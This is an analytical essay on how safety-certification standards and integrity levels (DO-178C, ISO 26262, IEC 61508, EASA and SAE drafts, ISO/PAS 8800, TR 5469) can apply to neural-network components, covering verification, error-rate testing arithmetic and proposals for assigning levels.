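Experts who can judge how much the DO-178C objectives prove about ordinary software would still struggle to do so for a learned component, a part of a system that gets its behavior from training. For example, a neural network that looks for pedestrians in camera images consists of a fixed calculation and a long list of numbers, the weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network gives the right answer on as many labelled example images as possible. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, point out that data determines the behavior of a learned component, as instructions determine that of ordinary software. Most of the activities required at a high integrity level concern instructions.

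### Five activities applied to weights

An assessor can trace the vessel's requirement to close the valve at 2.6 bar to a line of code that compares a reading with 2.6. Tracing in both directions shows that every requirement has code and that all code has a requirement. With a pedestrian detector, engineers can trace the requirement back to the hazard of hitting somebody, but they can trace it forward only to the weights as a whole. They also can't write the requirement out in full. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) suggests partial specifications, such as rules that anything standing up with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, and that anything 8 feet tall or more almost certainly isn't. Neither rule determines whether a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian. The rules are also hard to check, because "leg"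 and "torso" are as difficult to define for a camera image as "pedestrian". Assessors can still trace hazards to data. If the hazard analysis names wheelchair users at night, they can check that the training and test images include them.

Code review depends on a reviewer who can follow the reasoning in the code. A network may have millions of weights, and a bad weight looks no different from a good one. Reviewers can still examine the labels, the training script and the network's answers. Some tools show which parts of an image influenced an answer, and a reviewer can recognise a bad reason, such as identifying a ship by the water around it, without a written requirement. Salay and Czarnecki warn that other tools only generate the justification a person might have given, which is no evidence of how the network reached its answer.

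Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. The program that runs a network is mostly loops of multiplications and additions that every image passes through, so one image can run nearly every statement while testing almost nothing about the weights. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that at least one test image activates. Salay and Czarnecki think such measures can achieve the intent of the original ones. That seems optimistic, because the additional benefits Rushby saw in MC/DC depend on written requirements. A unit in a network has no requirement of its own, so covering it can't reveal a missing requirement.

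Coding rules, such as ISO 26262's rules to initialise variables and avoid recursion, prevent common programming mistakes and keep code readable. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that such rules don't apply to learned components and that machine learning has no generally accepted equivalents. The rules do apply to the program that runs the network, where one mistake could corrupt every answer.

Modular design divides a system into small parts, each with one job, so that people can understand and test them separately. A learned component can fit into such a design if it does one job and ordinary code connects it to the rest. But some networks convert camera images directly into steering commands, without separate parts for finding the lane or planning a path. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that any internal structure of such a network emerges from training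 and can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain it on slightly different data. They recommend that ISO allow machine learning only inside individual components.

### Counting the methods that still apply

In the 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues also reviewed the techniques in the software part of ISO 26262. They counted 75, of which 34 concern single units of software, and classified each of the 34 by whether it applies to a learned component unchanged, applies after adaptation or doesn't apply. About 40% of the 34 didn't apply. Techniques that ignore how a component works inside, such as testing boundary values, carried over unchanged. So did fault injection, since testers can break links in a network or change weights at random. Walk-throughs needed adapting, and the rule against using one variable name twice had no meaning for weights. Most of the highly recommended techniques that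 carried over were recommended for the lower ASILs.

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods in the same part and calculated how many remain usable in two situations. They gave a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averaged over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
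| A specification, but people can't interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian-detection network has neither a full specification nor weights that people can interpret. The paper gives no figure for that combination, but a method usable there must also be usable when only one of the two is missing, so the share of usable methods can't exceed 26% for verification and 52% for testing.

These counts are out of date, because they refer to the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which ISO replaced in 2018, and researchers have continued to look for ways to interpret networks. The more recent argument is about whether interpretation can ever go far enough. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can understand learned components thoroughly enough to make avoiding faults the main strategy. They don't think testing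 alone is enough either. In an October 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they write that engineers can assure traditional software "because we know exactly how it works". They would treat a learned component as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check it during operation. On this view the percentages matter less, because a review that technically applies to a network is weak evidence if the reviewers still don't know how the network works.

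### A component that is certainly imperfect

Development evidence can also support a numerical claim by raising the probability of perfection. For a learned component this seems impossible, for the following reasons:

1. A learned component gives wrong answers on some of the inputs that it will meet in use.
2. Some of those wrong answers are dangerous.
3. The component is therefore imperfect, and its probability of perfection is zero.
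4. In Rushby's formula the chance of imperfection is then 1, so the failure probability equals the rate at which the imperfect component fails.
5. Somebody has to measure that rate, because no record of careful development contains it.

Suppose a camera checks an equipment room for people before a fire system fills it with a smothering gas. On each demand, a network classifies one image as "empty" or "occupied". It errs on one image in 1,000, and we assume every error is dangerous. For an ordinary program, an assessor might accept a 1 in 100 chance that the program is imperfect and a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 if it is. Multiplying these gives a bound of 10⁻⁵. The network is known to make errors, so its chance of imperfection is 1 and the result stays at 10⁻³, the lowest failure probability in the SIL 2 band. Further reviews of the training process would not reduce the chance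 of imperfection.

The same network does far worse in a function that works continuously. In a car that processes ten images a second, it makes 36 errors an hour. Even if only one error in 100 were dangerous, its dangerous failure rate would be 36,000 times the SIL 1 limit. Lohn (2020) did a similar calculation in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*. He found that a classifier processing ten images a second needs an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail less than once in 1,000 hours, the rate he gives for aviation's lowest level. His table attaches an hourly rate to each software level, which DO-178C warns against, and he concedes that reading the levels as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice. The arithmetic still shows that a good classifier is far from the failure rate a continuous function needs.

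The first premise needs better support than it sometimes gets. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, infer that errors will always remain because deep networks aren't transparent. That doesn't follow, since a network that nobody understands could still be right every time. Delseny and colleagues give a better reason by listing three sources of error in learning. The type of network may be unable to represent the correct function, the training data is only a sample of the possible inputs, and the training procedure may stop short of the best weights. For most networks that interpret images, the simplest evidence is that they get some test images wrong.

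Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every test failure as serious at all ASILs, because developers of ordinary software can correct any error they know about. Salay and Czarnecki would accept a small error rate in hardware. A classifier's errors are systematic, but engineers have to tolerate them, as they tolerate wear in hardware.

Correcting a network one error at a time doesn't restore the argument from fault counts either. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit, N/(eT), holds only if correcting one fault doesn't affect the others. Retraining changes weights throughout the network, and Salay and colleagues note that a small change in the training data can lead to a very different network. The number of faults, N, may also be enormous. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the defects of large language models as individually rare but huge in number. With 10,000 faults (N) and a million test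 images (T), the limit is about 0.0037 per image, which is higher than the classifier's measured rate.

### Errors that last for one image

The second premise is weaker than the first, because a component's wrong answer does not always cause a dangerous system failure. A car's camera captures many images of a pedestrian as the car approaches. If the software fails to brake only when the network misses the person in ten consecutive images, most single errors do no harm. If errors were independent, ten consecutive misses would have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is negligible.

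Errors in consecutive images are far from independent, since the images are nearly identical. Suppose an error has a 90% chance of recurring in the next image. Errors then come in about 3.6 runs an hour, and about 39% of the runs last for ten images or more, so the car still misses somebody for a full second about 1.4 times an hour. If the chance of recurrence is only 50%, this happens about once in 28 hours. Filtering helps, but how much depends on how long errors last, which engineers have to measure on real sequences. Long runs are also likely to come from lasting conditions in which a driver has trouble too, such as low sun or a person half hidden by a parked van.

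So the objection shows that the error rate per image isn't the failure rate of the safety function. It doesn't make a claim of perfection plausible for the function, unless something other than the network can prevent the harm. Salay and Czarnecki's example is an obstacle detector. Nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", but engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and program it with radar or laser sensors. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, a detector that meets this specification would also detect every pedestrian in that range. The detector is ordinary software, so an assessor can give it a probability of perfection. By Littlewood and Rushby's reasoning, if the network misses a person on one approach in 1,000 and the detector has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the two would together fail on at most one approach in 100,000, apart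 from failures of the detector's sensors.

The development evidence in this design is about the guard. The guard covers only harm that a simple rule can recognise, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that a guard for perception may itself need AI. If the guard is a second network, its probability of perfection is zero, like the first network's. The two together can still fail less often than either alone, but some images are hard for both, so an assessor has to measure how often they fail together.

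### Proofs about small networks

Some networks have so few inputs that engineers can prove properties that hold for every possible input. The best-known case is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers replaced a very large table of advisories with 45 small networks of 300 units each. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or one of four kinds of turn.

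Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built *Reluplex*, a solver that either proves that a network has a stated property for every input in a range or finds an input that violates it. They proved that 42 of the networks never output the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They also found a violation of another property in the network they examined for it. Salay and Czarnecki treat such checking as a counterpart of static analysis. It can be stronger evidence than many reviews of ordinary code because it covers every input in the range.

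These proofs show that a learned component can have a nonzero probability of perfection. If a proof rules out the only dangerous behavior, an assessor can have some confidence that the network is perfect in that respect. The remaining doubt concerns the solver and the stated property. Bertolino and Strigini allowed the same kind of claim for larger ordinary programs.

A network can satisfy its proved properties and still fail at its purpose, because those properties may be the wrong ones. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed whole encounters between two aircraft rather than single advisories. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters that end in a collision.

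Engineers could also say what the ACAS Xu network was supposed to do, because the original table gave an advisory for each of its entries. A pedestrian detector has no such table. For camera images, the closest equivalent is to prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an image don't change the answer. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks et al., 2020) shows how such a proof could give an upper limit on the error rate when the input is a single number. If verified intervals around the known examples cover all but a fraction ε of the input range, and every input is equally likely, the error rate is at most ε. This assumes that the verifier is correct and that all points in an interval have the same right answer. The method would be almost useless for images, because a new photograph hardly ever differs from a stored one by only a tiny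 change to each pixel.

### The best possible classifier

Zhao and colleagues also propose a replacement for perfection, which is a classifier whose only remaining error is the Bayes error. This is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have, and it is above zero where the right answer is uncertain, for instance when two people label the same image differently. The rest of a classifier's error comes from the chosen type of network and from imperfect training. Development work can reduce both of these parts, and Zhao and colleagues regard reducing them to zero as its ultimate goal. An assessor might then have some confidence that a network is "possibly perfect" in this sense.

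In the formula, the failure probability cannot fall below the Bayes error. Suppose the Bayes error is one in 10,000, the assessor is 50% confident that the network achieves it, and the network errs on one in 1,000 images if it does not. The combined failure probability is 0.00055, a little over half the one-in-1,000 rate. More confidence would lower it, but never below one in 10,000.

Probably nobody could justify such confidence. Zhao and colleagues refer to research on training procedures that find globally optimal networks, but those networks are optimal at fitting the training examples, which is a different goal from making the fewest errors in use. Nobody knows the Bayes error of a task like recognising pedestrians either.

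In a weaker but more useful version of the idea, development evidence could give an assessor prior confidence that the error rate is below some value above zero, and testing could then raise that confidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate the increase with a conservative form of Bayesian inference, which uses only the stated belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the network errs on fewer than one image in 10,000 and needs 95% confidence that it errs on fewer than one in 1,000. In the worst case, the true rate is exactly one in 10,000 if the belief is right and just above one in 1,000 if it is wrong. The assessor then needs about 830 test images without an error, compared with the 3,000 required by the 3/p rule. With 50% initial confidence, the assessor needs about 3,300, so the development evidence does not reduce the testing required.

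The method therefore slightly contradicts the fifth premise, that only measurement can supply the rate. It still needs tests, as well as a number for the confidence that the development justifies. Zhao and colleagues show how to derive this number from robustness proofs but call the link between the other development activities and the error rate an open challenge. They expect that this link will have to come from expert judgment and records of similar networks, as it does for ordinary software.

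### Code written by an AI model

None of this applies to an ordinary program that an AI model wrote. The model's weights stay with the developer, and the plant's logic solver runs only the program. If a model writes the 500 lines that close the vessel's valve, reviewers can read them, trace them to requirements, measure coverage and attempt a proof. The program may be perfect, and an assessor can estimate the probability that it is.

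Under the development-rigor reading, a team that performs a level's required activities on generated code has done what the standard asks. But the team loses any evidence that came from a human author's training and habits, so it has to rely more on later checks. If the same model also writes the tests, one misreading of "2.6 bar" can appear in both the program and the tests, and the tests may then not catch the error. DO-178C's requirement for independent checks at Levels A and B is a good reason to have somebody else derive the tests. A second copy of the model would not be independent, because it could repeat the error, just as a backup copy of a program has the same bugs.

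### How care supports a measured rate

Most of the numerical claim for a learned component that interprets images therefore rests on measurement. Zhao and colleagues show that the share of wrong answers, weighted by the operational profile, is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. Kaindl and Kramer suggest using an upper limit on that share in the system's hazard calculation, where it would count towards the tolerable hazard rate. Learned components would then be assessed numerically, which ordinary software usually is not.

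A network that makes some errors is in one way easier to measure than a program that makes none. If it misclassifies 100 of 100,000 random test images, its error rate is below about 1.2 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and the test doesn't have to restart after each failure. But the figure is only as reliable as the test, so development discipline still matters there.

If the test set contains training images, the measured error rate will be too low. Suppose half of the test images are near copies of training images, on which the network is always right. A network that errs on two in 1,000 new images will then seem to err on one. Reusing a test set to choose among networks has a similar effect. If a team trains 20 networks that all err once in 1,000 images, and their errors are unrelated, each will make about ten errors on the same 10,000 test images. The best of the 20 will typically make about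 five. If the team picks that network and reports its score, it will report about half the true error rate without having cheated. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers specify in advance how they will divide the data, and a record that they did so is good evidence for the measurement.

Configuration control is needed to show that the product matches what was tested. Retraining produces a new network, even from the same data, so a rate measured on one set of weights isn't evidence about another. The image processing and camera angle must also be the same in the car as in the test vehicle, because even a slight difference in angle changes the network's inputs. An assessor can verify these things exactly, but not why the network produces the outputs it does.

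Labelling errors also limit what testing can show. If people mislabel one test image in 200, the test can't reliably distinguish a network that errs once in 1,000 images from one that errs once in 500, because most of the recorded disagreements will be the labellers' mistakes. Ladkin's requirement of perfect failure detection applies to labels too.

### Whether the test images represent use

The hardest condition to meet is that the test images come from the operational profile. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that most image collections fail it. The people who build these collections choose categories and fill each with convenient pictures, often from a web search. Statisticians call this quota sampling, and its error estimates lack the guarantees of a random sample. When other researchers built new test sets using the same process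 that produced two popular collections, classifiers trained on the originals did much worse on the new images. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that tests on withheld images have little statistical foundation and that larger collections won't help.

They are right about pictures gathered for convenience, but one of their arguments goes too far. They ask whether a billion images could be enough when vastly more are possible. The share of possible images that a random sample covers hardly matters. Three thousand random images without an error support an error rate below one in 1,000, however many images are possible. The difficulty is getting a random sample, which may be possible in a case they describe. A hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays don't change much from year to year, the collection serves as a random sample for that hospital, but not for any other.

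A carmaker could similarly record images from its own cars on ordinary roads, provided that it counts a sequence of similar images as one trial. The camera in the equipment room is harder to test, even though its target is a modest 10⁻³. The room may be full of smoke when the fire system relies on the camera, and ordinary pictures of the room contain none. No later calculation could correct for leaving smoke out of the test, so testers would have to produce it about 3,000 times, with and without people in the room, to support the target. Careful data collection would alert them to this, because somebody has to write down when the camera's output will be needed.

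Goldman and Tsotsos recommend judging a network by its decision process instead of its accuracy. Bloomfield and Rushby would agree that test results alone aren't enough, but they think nobody can understand the process well enough. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they write that a vehicle's learned perception builds its model of the world, and that from the viewpoint of dependability nobody can assure the model's accuracy. This is a strong objection to a claim like 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, where a rare kind of scene can account for most of the risk. It is weaker against a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands in a controlled setting, where engineers can list the conditions and test each one.

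### Whether care lowers the rate

Care with data can improve the network as well as the measurement. The evidence for this is better than for ordinary software in one respect, because experiments show directly that the data affects the errors. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a study in which systems that classify faces by gender did much better on lighter male faces than on darker female ones. They also note that networks absorb the biases of their training data and sometimes amplify them. A developer who finds the underrepresented groups and collects more images of them could plausibly reduce errors.

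These experiments fall well short of supporting a graded scale, because they compare particular data sets rather than degrees of discipline. A level would need evidence that a stricter set of data practices lowers the dangerous failure rate by a known factor. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki found that most good practices in machine learning had yet to achieve consensus. How an additional review or a stricter data requirement changes the error rate is an open question, as it is for SIL 2 and SIL 3.

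Learned components would be much easier to experiment on, however, than the development teams that Graydon and Holloway had in mind. A laboratory can train the same network many times, with and without a given practice, and count the errors on a fresh random sample. If one version gets one image in 1,000 wrong and the other gets one in 2,000 wrong, a test on 100,000 images would show a clear difference, about 100 errors against 50. At one error in 100 million images, the same comparison would take billions of labelled images. The method could show which practices are worth requiring for functions with modest targets, but for the highest levels somebody would have to assume that a practice that halves common errors also halves rare ones.

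## How standards and proposals assign levels to learned components

Standards bodies can't wait for such experiments, because manufacturers already want learned components in cars, aircraft and factory robots. Some bodies still define a level as a list of development activities and add new activities for data and training. Researchers have also proposed defining the level as a measured error rate. The oldest approach is to assign learned components no level, or to keep them out of functions where a failure could kill someone.

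### A ceiling at Level C

Aviation has one of the most detailed lists in preparation. SAE International, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its main document is numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the seventh draft.

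The draft leaves ordinary software under DO-178C and adds a layer for what the committee calls a machine learning constituent. Assessors treat this bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need as one unit. For a camera system that finds the runway, the constituent would include the network and the code that crops and scales the images. Including that code is sensible because a change in the scaling can alter the network's output as much as a change in the weights.

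Developers still do the usual hazard assessment, and the severity of a failure determines which objectives they must meet and what evidence they must produce. If the assessment calls for Level A or B, they can't use the document. The same limit applies to ground equipment for air traffic control, which has its own scales. The first issue also covers only components that learn from labelled examples before delivery and don't change afterwards. Delseny and colleagues had restricted their 2021 analysis in the same way, calling it a reasonable first step towards certification.

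The committee says that a deployed model is software, so it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also calls its approach performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These statements are hard to reconcile unless a "correct" model is one that meets a requirement permitting some errors. Under that reading, the numerical limit on errors comes from the system's requirements, and Level C itself still has no failure rate.

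Suppose an assessor did count the model's errors against the 10⁻⁵ per flight hour allowed for a major failure condition, the class that leads to Level C. By the 3/p rule, the applicant would need about 300,000 flight hours without a dangerous error. A manufacturer could plausibly collect that many from recorded flights, but could not collect the 3 billion hours needed for a catastrophic condition. The ceiling is therefore roughly where measurement becomes impractical, although the committee justifies it as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

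The limit on levels for learned components protects passengers only if the hazard assessment is right. Boeing rated the MCAS hazard low enough that the draft would have allowed a learned component to do the same job.

SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from August to mid-September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026, while its EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft due by 31 December 2026. A second issue is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

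### EASA's learning assurance

EASA calls its activities for data and training "learning assurance". In an overview paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and for evidence that the data represents the conditions of use. It also asks for defined requirements, robustness tests, configuration control, monitoring in service and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The developer must show that the model does its job "at an appropriate level of performance". EASA wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk, but the paper gives no failure rate for any degree of effort.

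EASA's AI levels, from 0 to 3, describe how much people leave to the system and are not integrity levels. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. A system's AI level does not indicate how often it fails, and bad advice to a pilot can be as dangerous as a bad automatic action. The 2024 edition of EASA's guidance has a separate chapter on scaling the objectives by risk.

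EASA applies the same principle to AI used as a tool. The tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, which can be done for a program written by an AI model. If a safety activity relies on the output without that verification, the organisation has to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

Much of this is still guidance or proposal. In the 2024 edition of its guidance (Issue 02), EASA states that the objectives are not yet definitive or detailed guidance, but may be invoked in individual certification projects. In November 2025 the agency published its first regulatory proposal on the subject, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications that respond to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in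 2026 to extend the framework to the rules for each branch of aviation, but EASA's list of recent work in the September 2026 paper doesn't include it. In June 2026 the agency published a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules) and Level 3 systems. Comments closed on 12 August.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Taken strictly, this would exclude most networks that interpret images, whatever level their developers worked to. EASA asks only for an explanation fit for the safety and operational context. A pilot who sees the detected runway outlined on a display can compare it with the view through the windscreen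 without knowing how the network found it. That comparison isn't possible in fog, when the system would be most useful.

### Cars, and the difficulty of the task

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and keeps its ASILs. Carmakers have to manage data sets through a separate lifecycle, from requirements to maintenance, and argue with evidence that the remaining risk from a learned component's errors is acceptable. The specification doesn't translate ASIL D, the highest level, into an error rate for a network. A pedestrian detector at that level would need the most convincing argument, and the carmaker and the assessor have to agree on what error rate the argument must support.

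Before then, carmakers could rely only on the lack of a rule against AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) described ISO 26262 as the only safety standard its authors knew of that allowed AI, because it didn't mention AI and so didn't advise against it.

Simon Diemert and colleagues proposed a different extension in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They combine the SIL assigned by the hazard analysis with a rating of the complexity of the component's task, which depends on how varied the inputs are and how loosely they determine the output. The result is an "AI-SIL", which developers use to choose their methods. If a network that reads a dial from a fixed camera and one that finds pedestrians in city traffic both performed SIL 2 functions, the pedestrian detector would need stricter methods.

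The AI-SIL partly corrects a weakness of the existing levels, which ignore a program's size. The additional rigor still has no measured effect on the error rate, so an AI-SIL is a better-informed requirement for development effort rather than a failure target. It is also unclear how to measure the variety of city traffic.

### A performance figure borrowed from sensors

Lists of activities are limited because a learned component's output can be wrong even if its developers followed a reliable process completely, as Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) point out in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*. They compare five ways of fitting learned components into the existing standards. One is to compare the component's measured error rate with a figure from IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 specification for sensors that protect people from machinery. Like a learned component's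 output, a sensor's readings vary with its surroundings, and the specification already sets a limit on dangerous readings for each SIL.

The condition is P > 1 − L/D, where P is the probability that an output falls within the safe range, L is the highest permitted frequency of dangerous failures per hour, and D is how many times an hour the machine relies on the component. Suppose a robot relies on a camera to stop when somebody enters its work area, which happens four times an hour. At SIL 3, L is 10⁻⁷, so the camera must miss fewer than one in 40 million entries (2.5 × 10⁻⁸).

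Morikawa and Matsubara quote that figure for SIL 3, which corresponds to performance class E in the specification. The last column below gives the 3/p rule's result for each class.

| Performance class | Highest probability of a dangerous output per request | Requests without a dangerous output (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 1,250 |
| B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| C | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
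| D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 million |
| E | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 million |
| F | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion |

The class E figure equals the SIL 3 limit divided by four, so it seems to assume about four requests an hour. It doesn't apply to a component that the machine relies on more often. For a robot that people approach 100 times an hour, dividing the SIL 3 limit by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ per request.

### What the SIL 3 figure would ask of a test campaign

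To support class E by counting, the robot's manufacturer would have to stage 120 million entries and have the camera detect every one. At one entry a minute, day and night, this would take 228 years. A hundred test cells would finish in a little over two years, but only if nobody retrained the network in the meantime, because Morikawa and Matsubara accept that the measurement must be repeated after retraining. The formula requires as much testing as an hourly rate, because at four requests an hour, 120 million requests take the same 30 million hours that SIL 3 needs.

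A network that only just meets the requirement would almost certainly fail the test, because it would make three errors on average in 120 million entries and have only about a 5% chance of making none. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to be about 58 times better than required. A longer test that tolerates some errors is fairer. If the manufacturer stages 680 million entries and accepts up to ten errors, the result supports the same claim, and a network about 2.7 times better than required would probably pass.

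False alarms from the test equipment do little harm because people can re-examine every recorded miss. Entries that both the network and the equipment fail to detect are more serious because no one will review them.

Morikawa and Matsubara illustrate their method with a network that measures the distance to an object and whose errors follow a normal distribution. Engineers can therefore estimate the standard deviation from a modest sample and calculate how often an error will fall outside the safe range. For class E, the range has to extend about 5.6 standard deviations to either side. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the robot needs a margin of about 56 centimetres.

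The reduction in testing comes entirely from assuming a normal distribution. Suppose that once in a million measurements, the network measures the wall behind the person instead of the person. A sample of 10,000 measurements would have a 99% chance of containing no such error, and the estimated spread would look excellent. But the true probability of a dangerous output would be 10⁻⁶, 40 times the limit. Gross errors like this are to be expected from a network that interprets images, so the normal distribution is least trustworthy in its tail, the part that matters for SIL 3.

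The two researchers rated their five concepts by cost and difficulty, and this one tied with reliance on past use for the best score. They also wrote that few people use the specification and that each industry would have to discuss whether it suits learned components. For SIL 3, the method takes little effort if one accepts the distribution and is nearly impossible otherwise.

### A share of the failure budget

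Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a number without borrowing one from sensors. Jens Braband worked at the railway supplier Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. Their argument has four steps:

1. The hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so the SIL depends on the consequences of a failure and not on the technology inside.
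2. A function that uses AI therefore gets its SIL in the usual way, and only the rules for assessing it may differ.
3. Machine learning fits a statistical model to data, so its decisions have a probability of error.
4. The assessor should charge that probability to the function's budget for random dangerous failures, next to the hardware.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The last is unusual because Braband and Schäbe in effect treat a network's errors as random, although they are systematic by IEC's definitions. Littlewood treats the failures of ordinary software the same way.

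They don't extend this to ordinary software, whose errors they regard as acceptably rare once developers have followed the prescribed methods. Because only the network's measured error rate counts against the budget, a supplier could improve the calculated total by replacing the network with a program whose error rate is unknown, without showing that anything fails less often.

Braband and Schäbe use the example of a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured number, calling an object "right" if the number is above a threshold. The measurements in each group are normally distributed, and calling a "left" object "right" is dangerous. The function has SIL 1 and acts on demand, so it may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe allocate half of this probability, 0.05, to the hardware and half to the classifier. The classifier's half is split between the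 chance of misclassifying an object (0.025) and the chance that the training sample gave a misleading mean or spread (0.0125 for each).

If the developers have 100 examples of "left" objects, this method puts the threshold about 2.6 estimated standard deviations above the mean of those examples. With the same split at SIL 4, where the whole function may fail on one demand in 10,000, the threshold moves to about 6.1. A thousandfold reduction in the failure probability thus requires a wider gap between the groups but no more data. This result again depends on the assumed distribution, and Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it supposes that the true model is known. Without that knowledge, a classifier allowed half the SIL 4 failure probability would need about 60,000 failure-free test demands, all from the operational profile.

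They acknowledge a gap and pose it as a problem for other researchers. Points on a plane belong to two groups, and nobody knows the process that generated them. They ask which assumptions, checkable in practice, would let a developer argue that a classifier for these points meets a given SIL. A camera image has millions of dimensions, so if nobody can answer this for two, they see no safety argument for at least some kinds of AI.

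### "Not recommended" in IEC 61508

Table A.2 in the software part of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and marks it as not recommended from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Many engineers believe that the standard already determines which levels allow learned components. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* interprets the entry as advice against AI in general at SIL 2 to SIL 4. It attributes this advice to the difficulty of achieving properties such as correctness with respect to the specification, simplicity and predictable behavior.

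Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. Part 7 explains the entry as using AI to forecast and correct faults in a system, with rules that developers derive from the specification. This describes a repair mechanism, probably the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades, that changes the system's behavior after a fault, whereas a network that detects people in a room performs the function itself.

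Even under the narrow reading, a developer who wants to use the gas-room camera in a SIL 2 function must still satisfy the rest of the standard, including requirements for a complete specification and for tests based on the program's internal structure. Morikawa and Matsubara believe that the current standards also rule out safety requirements that allow a stated probability of failure. However, IEC 61508 lets a developer use a "not recommended" technique with a justification that the assessor accepts.

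*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* also lists DO-178C among the standards that ban AI at high levels, which overstates the text of DO-178C. The obstacle SAE International and EUROCAE identify is that, from Level C upwards, DO-178C requires developers to trace low-level design to functional needs, which nobody can do for a neural network.

The railway standard EN 50128 has a similar entry on fault correction. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI where they need a high SIL, and calls for research that would change this. On the Copenhagen Metro, for instance, interlocking (which prevents conflicting train movements) and speed control are SIL 4 functions, and door control is SIL 3. The paper contrasts the tolerable hazard rates of such functions with the typical target accuracy of AI models, 80% to 99%.

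Accuracy must be converted to an hourly failure rate before it can be compared with the SIL 4 limit. If a model is 99% accurate, makes one safety decision an hour and every error is dangerous, it fails a million times more often than SIL 4 permits.

### Classes of technology

The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function, conventional equipment that guards an AI-controlled machine, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

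The report sorts the technology into three classes instead of creating a new scale of levels. Class I covers AI that developers can build and assess under the existing safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards aren't enough, but for which developers can find additional methods to establish the required properties. Class III covers AI for which no known set of methods is enough. Braband and Schäbe's threshold classifier would probably belong in Class I, since its rule is a single comparison that anyone can read. An image network might be in Class II for a narrow task in a controlled room and in Class III on a public road.

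The classes describe how well engineers can assess a technology, so they have no failure rates attached. The developer of a component at the highest SIL would first have to move it out of Class III and then show that the additional methods suffice. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives developers information but no binding requirements.

Its successor, TS 22440, is to contain requirements. The committee registered Part 1, "Requirements", as a project in May 2024 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). Part 2 is guidance and, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, covers the same three uses as the report. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on it on 11 April 2026. The British standards body BSI still listed the 2024 report as current in August 2026.

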